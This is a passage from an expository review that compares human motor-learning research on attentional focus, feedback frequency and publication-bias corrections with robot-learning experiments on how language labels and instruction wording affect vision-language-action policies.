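Chua and colleagues calculated these figures after removing outliers, which made up 18 of the 100 performance results and 10 of the 49 retention results. With every result included, the averages were 0.38 for performance and 0.69 for retention. Removing the outliers lowered both estimates and made the experiments look far more consistent. The share of variation in the performance results that chance could not explain fell from 76 to 14 per cent. Their rule almost guaranteed such a fall, because it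 removed any result whose confidence interval lay entirely outside the interval for the average.

They also found signs of publication bias, since smaller experiments on performance and retention tended to report larger effects. To see how much this could matter, they excluded every result that significantly favoured an external focus and averaged the rest. This average is a worst case if the bias consists only of withholding results that don't significantly favour an external focus, because the withheld results should then resemble the published ones that were averaged.

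The worst-case estimates were 0.16 for performance and 0.25 for retention, both clearly above zero. Chua and colleagues concluded that no amount of publication bias could account for the whole advantage. They were less sure about transfer, where the worst-case estimate was 0.10 and its confidence interval included zero.

### How missing results create an effect

Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments with 15 people in each group, and the instruction has no effect at all.

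- A result is significant if the groups differ by more than 2.048 × √(1/15 + 1/15) = 0.75 standard deviations, or g = 0.73 after the small-sample correction.
- By chance, about 25 of the experiments will pass this mark in favour of an external focus.
- Those 25 results will average about g = 0.89.

If journals published only those 25, readers would see a large benefit from an instruction that does nothing. Even if journals also published one in 20 of the other 975, the average would still be just under 0.3.

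The worst-case check works well against both filters. The other 975 results average −0.02, so a reviewer who looked only at published results of that kind would correctly find no benefit. But if researchers also abandon any experiment in which the internal-focus group does even slightly better, the remaining non-significant results all lie between 0 and 0.73 and average g = 0.26. A reviewer using the check would then find a benefit where there is none, about as large as the worst case of 0.25 for retention.

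The real filter can't have been that strict, because 7 of the 49 retention results favoured an internal focus. But the example shows why a positive worst case doesn't rule out bias. McKay and colleagues made this objection when they reanalysed the data in 2024. They argue that the worst case is valid only if publication depends only on whether a result is significant in the expected direction. Journals may also prefer results that narrowly miss significance to results that point the wrong way.

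### Two ways to correct for missing results

A selection model estimates the true effect and the chances of publication together. Suppose that 40 of every 100 published experiments, again with 15 people per group, significantly favour an external focus. A true effect of about 0.65 would produce that proportion without any bias. A true effect of 0.2 would make only about 8 in 100 experiments significant, but 40% of the published experiments would still be significant if journals published all 8 and only 12 of the other 92.

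The non-significant results help to distinguish these explanations, because they should average about 0.4 if the true effect is 0.65 but only about 0.15 if it is 0.2. The model finds the combination of true effect and publication chances that makes the published results most probable. Selection models differ in where they divide favoured from unfavoured results, for example at statistical significance or at an effect of zero.

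Funnel-plot regression uses the size of the experiments instead. A funnel plot shows each result against its standard error, which is larger for small experiments. Without bias, small experiments should scatter more widely than large ones but around the same average. If only significant results are published, the published small experiments will show larger effects on average, because they need a larger difference to reach significance. The regression fits a line through the results and extends it to a standard error of zero to estimate the effect in an infinitely large experiment.

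Suppose that experiments with about 12 people per group (standard error 0.4) average g = 0.6, and those with 50 per group (standard error 0.2) average g = 0.3.

- A straight line through these points is g = 1.5 × SE, which gives a corrected effect of 0.
- A curve based on the squared standard error is g = 0.2 + 2.5 × SE², which gives a corrected effect of 0.2.

Both fit the two points perfectly, but only the curve leaves any effect after the correction. Real data have more points but often don't show which to use. Small experiments may also have larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as closer supervision of the learners, in which case the regression corrects for a bias that isn't there.

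### The reanalysis

McKay and colleagues used nine accounts of how results get published: six selection models, both kinds of regression, and the possibility of no bias. They combined each account with the assumption that focus does or doesn't have an average effect, and that the effect does or doesn't vary between experiments, which gave 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 models. They then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to models that fitted the data better.

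| Advantage of an external focus (g) | Chua and colleagues, all results | Chua and colleagues, without outliers | Chua and colleagues, worst case | McKay and colleagues, corrected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.01 (0 to 0.17) |
| Retention | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.15 (−0.17 to 0.74) |
| Transfer | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.09 (−0.21 to 0.62) |

The corrected estimates are all close to zero, but the strength of the evidence differs. For performance, the data were more than 160,000 times as probable under models with publication bias as under models without it, and nearly six times as probable under models with no average effect as under models with one. For retention, the ratios were only 5.9 for publication bias and 1.3 for no average effect, so the retention data give almost no evidence on whether there is an average effect.

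The 0.15 for retention is a weighted average over models with and without an effect. Before looking at the data, McKay and colleagues gave a 50 per cent probability to an average effect of exactly zero, and the data raised this to about 57 per cent. Models with no effect contribute zero to the average, so the average effect in the other models, which have the remaining 43 per cent of the weight, must be about 0.15 / 0.43 = 0.35. Someone who thinks an effect of exactly zero is implausible could therefore reasonably expect a modest benefit for retention. The same calculation for performance gives only about 0.07.

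McKay and colleagues also checked whether researchers had highlighted their most impressive measure. For the retention tests, they collected other measures from the same papers and found an average effect of 0.60, compared with 0.74 for the measures Chua and colleagues had used. The difference was not significant (p = 0.21). If results are missing, the main reason is probably that whole experiments went unpublished.

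The effect varied greatly between experiments even after correction. For retention, the standard deviation of the true effects was 0.65. If those effects follow a normal distribution around 0.15, an internal focus would be better in about 41 per cent of situations. One possible reason is that an internal focus helps when the feel of the limb matters, as Gottwald and colleagues found in their experiments. But McKay and colleagues point out that the variation could also come from flawed methods, errors in the data or kinds of bias that their models missed.

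### Weak points in the correction

McKay and colleagues had already seen the results of Chua and colleagues, so they did not preregister their main reanalysis. They acknowledge that they may have corrected too much. They also reused the original data and an assumption behind it, which affects both sides of the dispute.

When the same people perform under both instructions, the precision of the comparison depends on how closely their two scores are correlated. Papers rarely report this correlation, so Chua and colleagues assumed it was 0.5 throughout. If 20 people did better with an external focus by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, the result would not be significant at a correlation of 0.5 (t = 1.57) but would be at 0.8 (t = 2.47). A researcher could therefore have published a significant result that the meta-analysis counts as non-significant.

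Such errors would put some of the favoured results into the worst-case average and make it too high. They would also make it harder for the selection models to detect the point at which publication becomes more likely. The retention and transfer results avoid this problem because they come from comparisons between separate groups.

### Later work on focus

Wulf's group does not appear to have published a reply to McKay and colleagues. Wulf (2016), in *An external focus of attention is a condition sine qua non*, had answered other critics by pointing out that studies of many different tasks consistently found benefits. This consistency is weaker support than it sounds, because the retention experiments averaged about 16 people per group, and with groups that small even a true effect of 0.58 would be significant only about 35 per cent of the time. Success in nearly every experiment would therefore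 be suspicious. But only 16 of the 39 retention results that Chua and colleagues kept were significant in favour of an external focus. That is roughly what an effect of 0.58 would produce, so the share of significant results doesn't reveal the bias by itself.

Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the pooled mean*, calculated prediction intervals, which show where the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall. Without any correction for bias, the interval was −0.33 to 1.09 for performance, −0.65 to 2.01 for retention and −0.65 to 1.66 for transfer. All three intervals include zero, so even without that correction we can't be confident that an external focus will help in a new task.

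They also measured how much of the evidence points the other way. For example, three invented effects of −0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 have an average of 0.30, but their average size ignoring the sign is 0.43. The difference of 0.13 comes entirely from the negative result and is 31 per cent of 0.43. In the real data, which also include the uncertainty of each result, this share was 36 per cent for transfer, 21 per cent for retention and 14 per cent for performance. The average is therefore the poorest guide for transfer, which is also the test closest to what coaches want, since a match never repeats the practice conditions exactly.

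Zeng and colleagues conclude that the recommendation to use an external focus survives correction for publication bias, but two features of their analysis make this less reassuring. They used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary results to make a funnel plot symmetrical, and this lowered the performance average by only 0.09. They also required only that the uncorrected average be larger than the amount subtracted. McKay and colleagues' correction would meet that requirement too, even though it lowered the average from 0.38 to 0.01.

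Their account of the dispute also contains errors. They describe the reanalysis as a single selection model applied to a larger collection of studies, but it was 36 models applied to the data that Chua and colleagues had collected. They therefore attribute the greater inconsistency of the performance results to extra studies, although the removal of outliers explains it.

In *The farther, the better*, Zang, Guo and Wang (2025) pooled 20 comparisons with 497 participants and found that a far external focus improved immediate performance by 0.30 standard deviations more than a near one. The advantage was 0.50 for experienced performers and a non-significant 0.10 for novices. Chua and colleagues had earlier found an overall advantage of 0.22, which McKay and colleagues corrected to −0.01. Zang and colleagues checked for bias with funnel plots and a test of their symmetry but did not fit selection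 models, so they did not resolve the doubt raised by that correction.

Some of their "near external" cues were also arguably internal. In one putting study, the cue was to focus on the hands gripping the club and the position of the elbows. In a volleyball study, it was to concentrate on "your platform", the players' term for their joined forearms. Comparisons like these may partly measure the difference between attending to the body and attending to a target.

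*The effectiveness of different attentional foci* (Favre-Bulle et al., 2024) is a network meta-analysis of 12 trials in sport that included other kinds of focus. This method compares two instructions indirectly, through a third that researchers have tested against both. At the end of practice, performance was 0.99 standard deviations better with an external focus than in the control condition, though the trials were inconsistent. A holistic focus ranked highest on retention and transfer tests, but only one trial had used it, so another trial is needed to check the ranking.

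### A failed replication

Researchers who use statistical corrections for publication bias have to guess which results are missing. A replication avoids this guesswork because the researchers commit to reporting the result before they know it.

*Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (Murphy, Caldwell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 replications of significant findings published between 2016 and 2021. The new samples averaged 33 people, compared with 17 in the originals. Fourteen replications were significant, but only seven of those were also compatible in size with the original. The median effect shrank by 75 per cent. Some shrinkage was likely, because the team chose only significant findings. The 25 studies also had to suit the available volunteers and equipment, so they can't represent the whole field.

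One of the 25 was a 2017 experiment by Hill and colleagues on attentional focus in running, which both sides of the dispute had included in their pooled data. The online replication atlas lists a failed replication in FORRT's entry for the paper, *Further Evidence for an External Focus of Attention in Running*. The replication's result was either not significant or in the opposite direction, and its effect differed from the original by 5.7 times the standard error of the difference. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but differences in the runners or the procedure may have contributed.

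Removing one result out of 100 would barely change the average for performance. The replication also tested for an immediate effect on people who could already run, so it isn't direct evidence about learning.

### Feedback frequency

The guidance hypothesis predicts that the effect of less frequent feedback reverses between practice and a delayed test, so a meta-analysis has to test the change itself. Finding a significant effect at one time but not at the other isn't enough, because the two effects may be almost the same size.

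Marschall and colleagues tested the prediction in 2007, partly by counting how many studies found each result, a method called vote-counting. Vote-counting is misleading when studies are small. If the true effect were 0.4 standard deviations and every experiment had 15 people per group, fewer than one in five would be significant, and a reviewer counting them would wrongly conclude that feedback frequency didn't matter. Marschall and colleagues also pooled the results and looked for moderators, which makes better use of small studies.

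In *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) analysed 61 papers with 2,228 participants. Giving feedback less often had no significant effect during practice, soon afterwards or on delayed tests, and the effect did not differ significantly between these times. The results varied considerably, and no moderator explained why. McKay and colleagues also estimated that the studies were severely underpowered, so most had little chance of detecting a real effect.

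The preregistered *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* found that reduced feedback had an advantage of g = 0.06 on retention tests soon after practice and 0.21 on delayed tests. The difference of 0.15 is in the direction that the guidance hypothesis predicts, but it was not significant (p = 0.47). That p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.26 to 0.56, so the data are compatible with no change between the tests or a substantial one.

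Only 37 of the 74 articles eligible for that analysis provided enough data, even after the researchers emailed authors and measured points on published graphs. The two meta-analyses cover the same literature and may belong to the same project, so they should not count as independent findings. They make it hard to defend the textbook rule that frequent feedback harms learning in general. They provide much less evidence about particular cases, such as summary feedback on a timing task, where single experiments found clear reversals.

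### Self-chosen practice

McKay, Yantha and colleagues found substantial publication bias in studies that let learners choose some part of their practice (*Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*, 2022). After they corrected for this bias with a selection model, the average benefit was g = 0.11, which is consistent with the very small advantage that St. Germain and colleagues found.

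In another analysis, McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2022) estimated that studies of choice and of raised expectations had an average statistical power of 6 per cent. Even if an instruction does nothing, 5 per cent of experiments will be significant at the usual threshold, so the typical study could hardly tell a real effect from none.

### What "not distinguishable from zero" means

McKay, Yantha and colleagues call the benefit of choice "small and not currently distinguishable from zero", although the 95 per cent interval around their corrected estimate, 0.05 to 0.18, excludes zero. They probably say this because the interval is based on one model of publication bias and doesn't include uncertainty about the model itself. A slightly different assumption could move such a small estimate to zero.

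The phrase describes the evidence and does not mean that the effect is zero. For external focus and retention, the interval from −0.17 to 0.74 includes a slight disadvantage, no effect and a benefit larger than the one Chua and colleagues reported, and the data can't distinguish between them. For performance, the interval from 0 to 0.17 also includes zero but is much narrower, so a large average benefit is unlikely if the models are adequate.

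An average effect near zero could also result from benefits in some tasks and harm in others, just as the average in the walking trial could combine opposite effects in different patients.

Larger experiments would help. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15, an experiment needs about 700 people in each of two groups, more than the 1,274 people in all the retention studies that Chua and colleagues kept. McKay and colleagues recommend that laboratories collect data jointly and use Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result.

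## Robot experiments on language added to demonstrations

Robot researchers can compare instructions more easily than sports scientists can. They train two policies on the same recorded demonstrations, changing only the sentences that accompany the demonstrations, and test each policy hundreds of times in simulation. Both policies can also start from an identical state, which is impossible with people.

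But each trained policy counts as only one learner, no matter how many times it is tested. If a policy succeeds in 100 of 240 attempts, the result measures how good that policy is, much as 240 putts would measure how good one golfer is. Training involves chance, so a second run on the same data can produce a better or worse policy. Even the most careful of these comparisons has had only two learners per group.

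### Labels for tasks, subtasks and movements

Most robot datasets contain very few words. LeRobot, an open-source project for robot learning, stored only one sentence for each demonstration until it added a way to attach language throughout a recording. A sentence such as "put the carrot in the pot" has to cover reaching, grasping, lifting and letting go, which need quite different movements.

Engineers can label the same recording at several levels of detail. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot filling a fruit bowl. The task label covers the whole job, from opening the cabinet to closing it. A subtask label covers one part, such as transferring the apple into the bowl. A movement label covers about a second of motion, such as "lift the apple".

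Labels also differ in whether they describe the robot's body, as in "move the arm up", or where an object ends up, as in "put the apple in the bowl". This is the closest robot counterpart to internal and external focus. It is a separate choice from how finely to divide the recording, since "lift the apple" describes a short movement without mentioning the arm. In practice, though, there is less to say about where objects end up when the movement is shorter, so an experiment that adds finer labels usually adds more words about the arm as well.

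New labels take little work to add because an AI model can write them from the video. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, turned 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands this way. Some commands named subtasks or movements, and others gave positions in the camera image, such as "grasp the object at" followed by a pair of coordinates. A position can help when the robot can pick up an object but was never given a name for it in training. Chen and colleagues found that the best style of command depended heavily on the task.

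### RT-H and the language of movements

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced movement-level labels of this kind. Earlier systems gave names to fixed, hand-programmed movements. In RT-H, the policy learns how to carry out a phrase like "move arm forward" in each situation, so the same phrase can produce a slight downward tilt near one object and a turn of the gripper near another.

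People were unreliable at writing these labels, partly because camera angles misled them about the arm's direction. Belkhale and colleagues therefore computed the labels from the robot's movement data. A program describes the movement along each dimension in words, leaves out small movements and lists the rest in order of size. An arm that is mainly going forward while the gripper starts to close gets the label "move arm forward and close gripper". The program produced more than 2,500 different phrases.

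The policy then works in two steps. It predicts a phrase z from the images I and the task instruction ℓ, and then predicts the actions A from all three:

π(A, z | I, ℓ) = π(z | I, ℓ) × π(A | I, ℓ, z)

Belkhale and colleagues trained RT-H on 100,000 demonstrations and tested it on eight difficult tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios, with ten attempts at each. It succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than RT-2, which predicts actions directly from the task. With 80 attempts per policy, chance could produce a gap almost that large. RT-H also had lower prediction errors on recordings held back from training. On the more varied tasks, the error was 27.7 for RT-2, 23.6 for RT-H, and 17.8 when RT-H was given the correct phrase instead of predicting its own. The last figure is unsurprising because the program had computed the phrase from the movement that the policy had to predict.

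The words themselves seem to matter, because performance fell sharply when Belkhale and colleagues replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number, even though the numbers marked the same distinctions. Phrases such as "move arm up" and "move arm up and right" share words, which probably lets the policy apply what it learns about one to the other. But another version, which sorted similar movements into numbered groups without using words, did only slightly worse than RT-H overall and better on the two jar tasks, so some of the benefit must come from dividing movement into types.

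An operator can also correct RT-H by typing a phrase such as "move arm left" when the arm is about to miss. With these corrections, it succeeded almost every time. Further training on 30 corrected episodes per task also improved its unaided performance, whereas RT-2's success rate fell from 25 to 13 per cent after training on corrections that people had made by remote control. Of the methods in these experiments, RT-H's typed corrections are the closest to a coach's feedback, and they refer only to the arm.

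### Motion labels against a plain task label

In *How to Instruct Your Robot* (May 2026), Kim, Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of description of the same demonstrations. For each recording, an AI model wrote separate descriptions of the gripper's motion, the objects in the scene, the arm's posture, and the reason for the action. They trained one policy with each kind of description and a fifth with only the one-line task label. All five started from π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence.

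In a simulated kitchen with 17 tasks, motion descriptions were the best single kind on average, but only just, with 46 per cent success against 44 per cent for the task label alone. The averages hide large differences. With motion descriptions, success at sliding a dishwasher rack rose from 38 to 75 per cent, and success at placing a mug in a coffee machine from 29 to 60 per cent. A second set of simulated tasks produced a different ranking:

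| Success rate (%) | Task label only | Gripper motion | Scene | Arm posture | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 38 | 47 | 49 | 42 | 48 |
| Pick up and place | 64 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Place next to another object | 16 | 17 | 19 | 14 | 23 |
| Place according to colour | 41 | 46 | 40 | 45 | 39 |

Neither set of results compares motion wording with destination wording. None of the four descriptions is only about where an object should go. The scene description lists what is in the room, and the motion description may mention the object's movement as well as the gripper's. Kim and colleagues also kept the task label and added the descriptions to it, so every policy was still given the goal. The equivalent in golf would be telling every player to hole the ball and telling some of them to think about their arms as well.

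The posture descriptions come closest to a pure internal cue, because Kim and colleagues asked only for the arm's position, not the action. In the kitchen they were markedly less useful than the motion descriptions. Leaving out what the robot is doing is enough to explain this, so the result is not clear evidence of the usual disadvantage of an internal focus.

The ranking also changed when Kim and colleagues trained one policy on a mixture of all the descriptions and varied only what it received during the test. The policy succeeded in 44.3 per cent of attempts with the task label alone, 46.1 with motion added, 47.4 with posture, 48.4 with the scene and 50.1 with the reason. Motion, which had ranked first among the four additions, now ranked last. Each condition had only 340 attempts, so each figure could easily be off by five points, and the order means little.

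Kim and colleagues conclude that no description is best for every task and that choosing the right one for each task would raise success in the kitchen to 52 per cent. Part of that gain is probably luck. If a policy succeeded 40 per cent of the time whatever the description, and researchers tested it five times with 100 attempts each, the best of the five results would average nearly 46 per cent. Luck can't account for the difference on the dishwasher rack, but it could account for many of the smaller differences. Kim and colleagues also trained a small model to choose and write the descriptions, and success with it reached 49 per cent. This is better evidence that the choice matters, because the model had to choose before seeing the test results.

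### Several levels and wordings at once

In the October follow-up, Kim and colleagues moved from short tasks to longer ones with changing instructions. They tested policies on ten kitchen tasks with two to four subtasks each, such as rinsing bowls or restocking them. They again used π0.5 and gave every policy the same amount of training, but varied the language. Some policies learned from labels at several levels, and some from several wordings of each label. The wordings described the arm's motion or the object's destination, or stated the instruction tersely or conversationally.

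During the tests, an instructor gave the policy one step at a time. In one condition, the researchers wrote the steps, and the simulator's records showed when each was complete. In the other, Anthropic's model Fable 5 wrote the whole plan at the start from the task description and the first camera images, and a smaller model used the camera feed to determine when to move to the next step. Every policy received the same plan.

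| Labels used in training | Success with the researchers' steps (%) | Success with Fable 5's steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | 40.6 | 38.1 |
| Task and subtask | 41.7 | 40.2 |
| Several levels | 45.6 | 44.0 |
| Subtask, in several wordings | 42.5 | 40.6 |
| Several levels, in several wordings | 51.7 | 48.5 |

A policy given only the overall task, without the steps, succeeded 16.9 per cent of the time. Receiving the steps therefore mattered much more than how the labels divided or worded them. When Fable 5 gave the instructions, the full mixture of labels scored 10.4 points higher than subtask labels alone. About 2 points came from repeating the overall task, 4 from the finer levels and 4.5 from the extra wordings.

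The full mixture did better in both training runs, with 49.2 per cent against 39.2 in one and 47.9 against 37.1 in the other. Two runs are very few, and each had its own set of test episodes, so the results can't show how much of the variation comes from training. The tests used new kitchens, but the training had included demonstrations of all ten tasks. The experiment therefore shows that richer labels help a robot do familiar tasks in unfamiliar kitchens, but it didn't test whether they help with unfamiliar tasks.

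Kim and colleagues also had Fable 5 reword its own instructions. This lowered success by 4.2 percentage points for the policy trained on subtask labels and by 0.9 for the one trained on the full mixture. These figures come from a single training run with 240 attempts per condition, so the difference is ten lost successes against two. It also depends on which AI model wrote the original plan. With plans from Opus 5, rewording lowered the subtask policy's success by 1.3 points and the full-mixture policy's by 1.7. With plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the subtask policy gained 0.4 points and the full-mixture policy lost 1.3. Averaged over all three planners, the losses are 1.7 points for the subtask policy and 1.3 for the full-mixture policy, which is hardly a difference. Some rewordings also added information. For example, "Open up the cabinet" became an instruction to grasp the door handles and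 swing the doors open.

The experiment used motion wording and destination wording only as parts of a mixture, so no policy learned from one without the other. The two also overlapped, because the motion version of the apple instruction ends with releasing the apple "into the bowl", which names the destination.

In a smaller test that comes closer to a direct comparison, Kim and colleagues gave two of the policies simple commands and measured whether the robot moved far enough in the right direction. The policy trained on several levels obeyed "lift the object up" in 83 per cent of attempts and "move the arm up" in 75 per cent, compared with 25 and 11 per cent for the policy trained on subtask labels. Both policies scored higher on the object command, but this may be because the robot had to move only 16 cm to pass, compared with 34 cm for the arm command. The test shows that movement labels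 taught the policy to follow movement commands, which subtask labels had largely failed to do.

Wordings that describe a destination can differ from each other as much as they differ from wordings that describe a motion. In a crossword game with lettered cubes, the instructing model normally named a square on the board, such as 1A. When Kim and colleagues banned these names, it had to use descriptions like "to the left of the B cube". The average score over five games fell from 15.6 to 5.6 with the richer labels and from 14.4 to 2.8 with subtask labels. Both kinds of instruction gave the cube's destination, but the descriptions sometimes left the exact square unclear.

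### Mixing coarse and fine instructions

Chiu and Chu (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition*, studied the same idea in a much smaller policy. They split each demonstration at moments when the arm almost stopped, had an AI model describe each piece, and corrected the descriptions by hand. During training the policy sometimes received the task label, sometimes the description of the current piece, and sometimes both.

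On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, average success rose from 68.1 per cent with task labels to 72.5 per cent with a mixture of instruction types, but success on the group of longest tasks fell slightly, from 48 to 46.5 per cent. Chiu and Chu suggest that switching between kinds of instruction can confuse the policy unless it also tracks which stage it has reached. When they also trained the policy to classify the current stage, success rose to 63.5 per cent on the long tasks and 77.25 per cent overall.

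When Chiu and Chu then replaced the fine descriptions with labels such as "Task 1. Step 2", which mark the stage without describing what to do, average success fell to 70.5 per cent. As in RT-H, labels that described the movement worked better than labels that only numbered it. Success also dropped, to 73.1 per cent, when they cut the share of task labels in the training from 60 to 50 per cent and used more fine descriptions instead.

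Better labels help little if the policy does not respond to them. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one model plans and another controls the robot. Making the planner eight times larger did not steadily improve success rates, which were 76.0, 70.7 and 73.3 per cent for the small, medium and large versions. Training the controller further on a single instruction cut success from 73.3 to 32.0 per cent, because the controller then responded less to other instructions. In a separate comparison, a controller did worse after extra training on demonstrations from the test environment. Hu and colleagues think it had become worse at following instructions, including slight rewordings of familiar ones.

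This loosely resembles the benefit of varied practice in people, as with the children who learned to toss beanbags more accurately by practising from other distances. But a controller trained on one instruction has also been trained on only one task, so the result can't separate the effect of the single instruction from that of the single task.

### When one word changes the result

Rewording an instruction can lower a policy's success rate far more than the October experiment suggests. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, searched for single changes of wording that made a policy succeed or fail. A version of π0.5 switched on a stove in all of its attempts when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but in 2 per cent when it was "switch on the hot plate". In another task, replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the same policy's success rate by 56 points. The success rate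 of an older model, π0, rose by 44 points when "Pepsi" was written without a capital letter.

These are the most extreme cases from a deliberate search. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. A gap of 98 points over 50 attempts per phrase is too large for chance to explain.

The usual remedy is to train on many wordings, as Kim and colleagues did. This helps, but the version of π0 that Watts and Cui tested had already been trained this way and still showed differences of up to 61 points between wordings. They found another remedy that leaves the policy unchanged. A language model analysed which phrasings had worked and wrote 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". A second model then applied these rules to rewrite each instruction before the robot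 started, much as a coach might learn to use the learner's vocabulary. On π0.5's familiar tasks, success rose from 93.6 to 97.8 per cent.

The policy was sensitive to wording mainly on tasks from its final stage of training, where convoluted wording cut success from 97 to 47 per cent. On other tasks, success was 52 per cent with the standard wording and 48 per cent with the convoluted one. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy responds to language only where training has taught it to.

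A policy can therefore seem robust to rewording because it ignores the instruction. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rewording lowered the success of π0.5 on one-armed tasks by 19 per cent and that of ACT, another imitation-learning policy, by only 0.3 per cent. The researchers suspect that ACT ignores the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports the same problem in several vision-language-action models. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that scores also depend on how researchers construct the new wordings, and that one test of language could not replace another.

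Policies may fail on reworded instructions because of how they turn language into action, rather than because they misunderstand the words. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared the movements that policies produced after a rewording with those for each task's standard instruction. The movements still carried information about the intended task, so a complete loss of the task's meaning could not explain the drop in performance. When the researchers intervened inside the network, they found that information about the correct task had survived in the language part but was used incorrectly by the part that produces actions.

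### Does the human distinction carry over?

Most explanations of why an internal focus harms people can't apply to a policy. A policy has no conscious control to interfere with automatic movement, doesn't become self-conscious when an instruction mentions its arm, and has no store of rules to fall back on under pressure. If motion wording and destination wording affected a policy differently, the cause would have to be something else. For example, the two wordings might make different features of the situation useful for predicting the action.

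In an invented example, a plate stands 10 cm to the left of a cup in half the demonstrations and 10 cm to the right in the other half. The policy is trained to predict the sideways movement by reducing its average squared error. A policy that has learned to locate the plate in the picture gets the side right nine times out of ten.

| Smallest possible error (cm²) | Without using the picture | After learning to locate the plate |
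|---|---|---|
| "Put the cup on the plate" | 100 | 36 |
| "Move the arm left" or "move the arm right" | 0 | 0 |

With the destination label and no picture, the policy's best prediction is no sideways movement, which gives a squared error of 10² = 100. Once it can identify the plate's side correctly 90% of the time, its best prediction is 8 cm towards that side, and learning to find the plate has cut the error to 0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 18² = 36. The motion label already gives the correct movement, so learning to use the picture would not reduce the error.

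If this is right, motion wording should work better as long as someone supplies the correct direction, and worse when the instruction only names the plate. A withdrawal test could reveal this dependence. RT-H largely avoids the problem because the policy must predict the phrase from the picture before using it. The labels in both studies by Kim and colleagues reduce the problem because they usually name objects or goals alongside the motion.

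Gottwald and colleagues argue that the best focus of attention is the one that matches the information guiding the task. This human theory carries over to artificial agents because it is about information, not consciousness. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes something similar in simulated agents that learned by trial and error, without verbal instructions. The agents relied more on signals about their own bodies than on vision when pressing buttons, but more on vision when parking a remote-controlled car. Vision became more important in the button task when the buttons moved around. The robot experiments that compared different descriptions also fit this theory, since the most useful description changed with the task.

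Human experiments also help explain why typed corrections work so well. RT-H has already learned to move its arm left, so the operator only has to tell it when to do so. Similarly, people in the rotated-cursor experiment already knew how to reach and only had to be told where to aim.

Other findings from human motor learning are a poor guide to how robots respond to language. An internal focus is supposed to harm a golfer, but nothing so far suggests that mentioning the arm harms a policy, and in RT-H it clearly helped. Masters would expect a long list of instructions to make a skill fragile, yet Kim and colleagues got better results by adding more description. No theory of motor learning would predict that a policy able to switch on a stove could fail when the instruction says "hot plate" instead.

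Nobody has yet run a robot version of the comparison between "foot" and "wheels". It would need two sets of labels for the same demonstrations, equally long and detailed, one describing the arm's motion and the other only the object's destination. Several policies would have to learn from each set and then be tested on both kinds of instruction, so that a policy did not score higher merely because the test used familiar words. Kim and colleagues already have most of the labels, although they would have to remove mentions of the bowl from the motion version.

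The result would also interest sports scientists. A policy can't consciously attend to its movements, so if destination wording produced better policies with the amount of information matched, part of its advantage in people might also come from what the words encourage a learner to use, rather than from avoiding disruption of automatic control. If the two wordings did equally well, explanations that depend on a conscious learner would be more plausible.

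## Dependence on instructions in robots and software agents

If a robot succeeds as often without its instruction as with it, it may have learned the task thoroughly, or it may never have used the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports a policy that received no instructions in training or in tests on 24 simulated tasks. It succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts, close to the 47.8 per cent for a policy with instructions, because the scenes largely showed which task to perform.

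Blanking out the words is therefore not enough to show how a policy uses them. Engineers need a different test for each of these problems:

| Problem | What the engineer changes | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions: the scene already predicts the task | The instruction, in the same scene | The robot does the scene's usual task |
| Blind obedience: the words override other evidence | The scene or the demonstration, with the same instruction | The robot acts as if nothing had changed |
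| Guidance dependence: the policy works only while someone tells it each step | The step-by-step instructions, leaving the overall goal | The robot fails at a task it could do with the steps |

### Ignored instructions

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, kept the objects in LIBERO scenes in place and gave the robot the instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene. They first tested OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy. In one group of ten tasks, all the tasks start from the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them, and the policy followed the new instruction in 97 per cent of episodes. In another group, where each task has its own arrangement of objects, it followed the new instruction in at most 1 per cent of episodes and did the scene's usual task in nearly all the others. A single policy trained on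 both groups showed the same pattern, so the difference came from the scenes.

Given gibberish instead of an instruction, the policy still succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when the arrangement showed which task was meant. When only the words could identify the task, it succeeded about 10 per cent of the time. It did so by defaulting to one task, such as turning on the stove, which was sometimes the right one, and not through partial understanding.

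π0.5 made more use of the words where the arrangement predicted the task, but not to much advantage. It did the instructed task in 28 per cent of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30 per cent and neither in 42 per cent.

A policy can also respond to an instruction without following its meaning. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), the policy π0.5 completed a task in 29 of 30 attempts when told not to do it, and in 26 of 30 with the normal instruction. The researchers could use a policy's internal activity to identify the type of prompt with more than 99 per cent accuracy, so the information was available but had little influence on the action.

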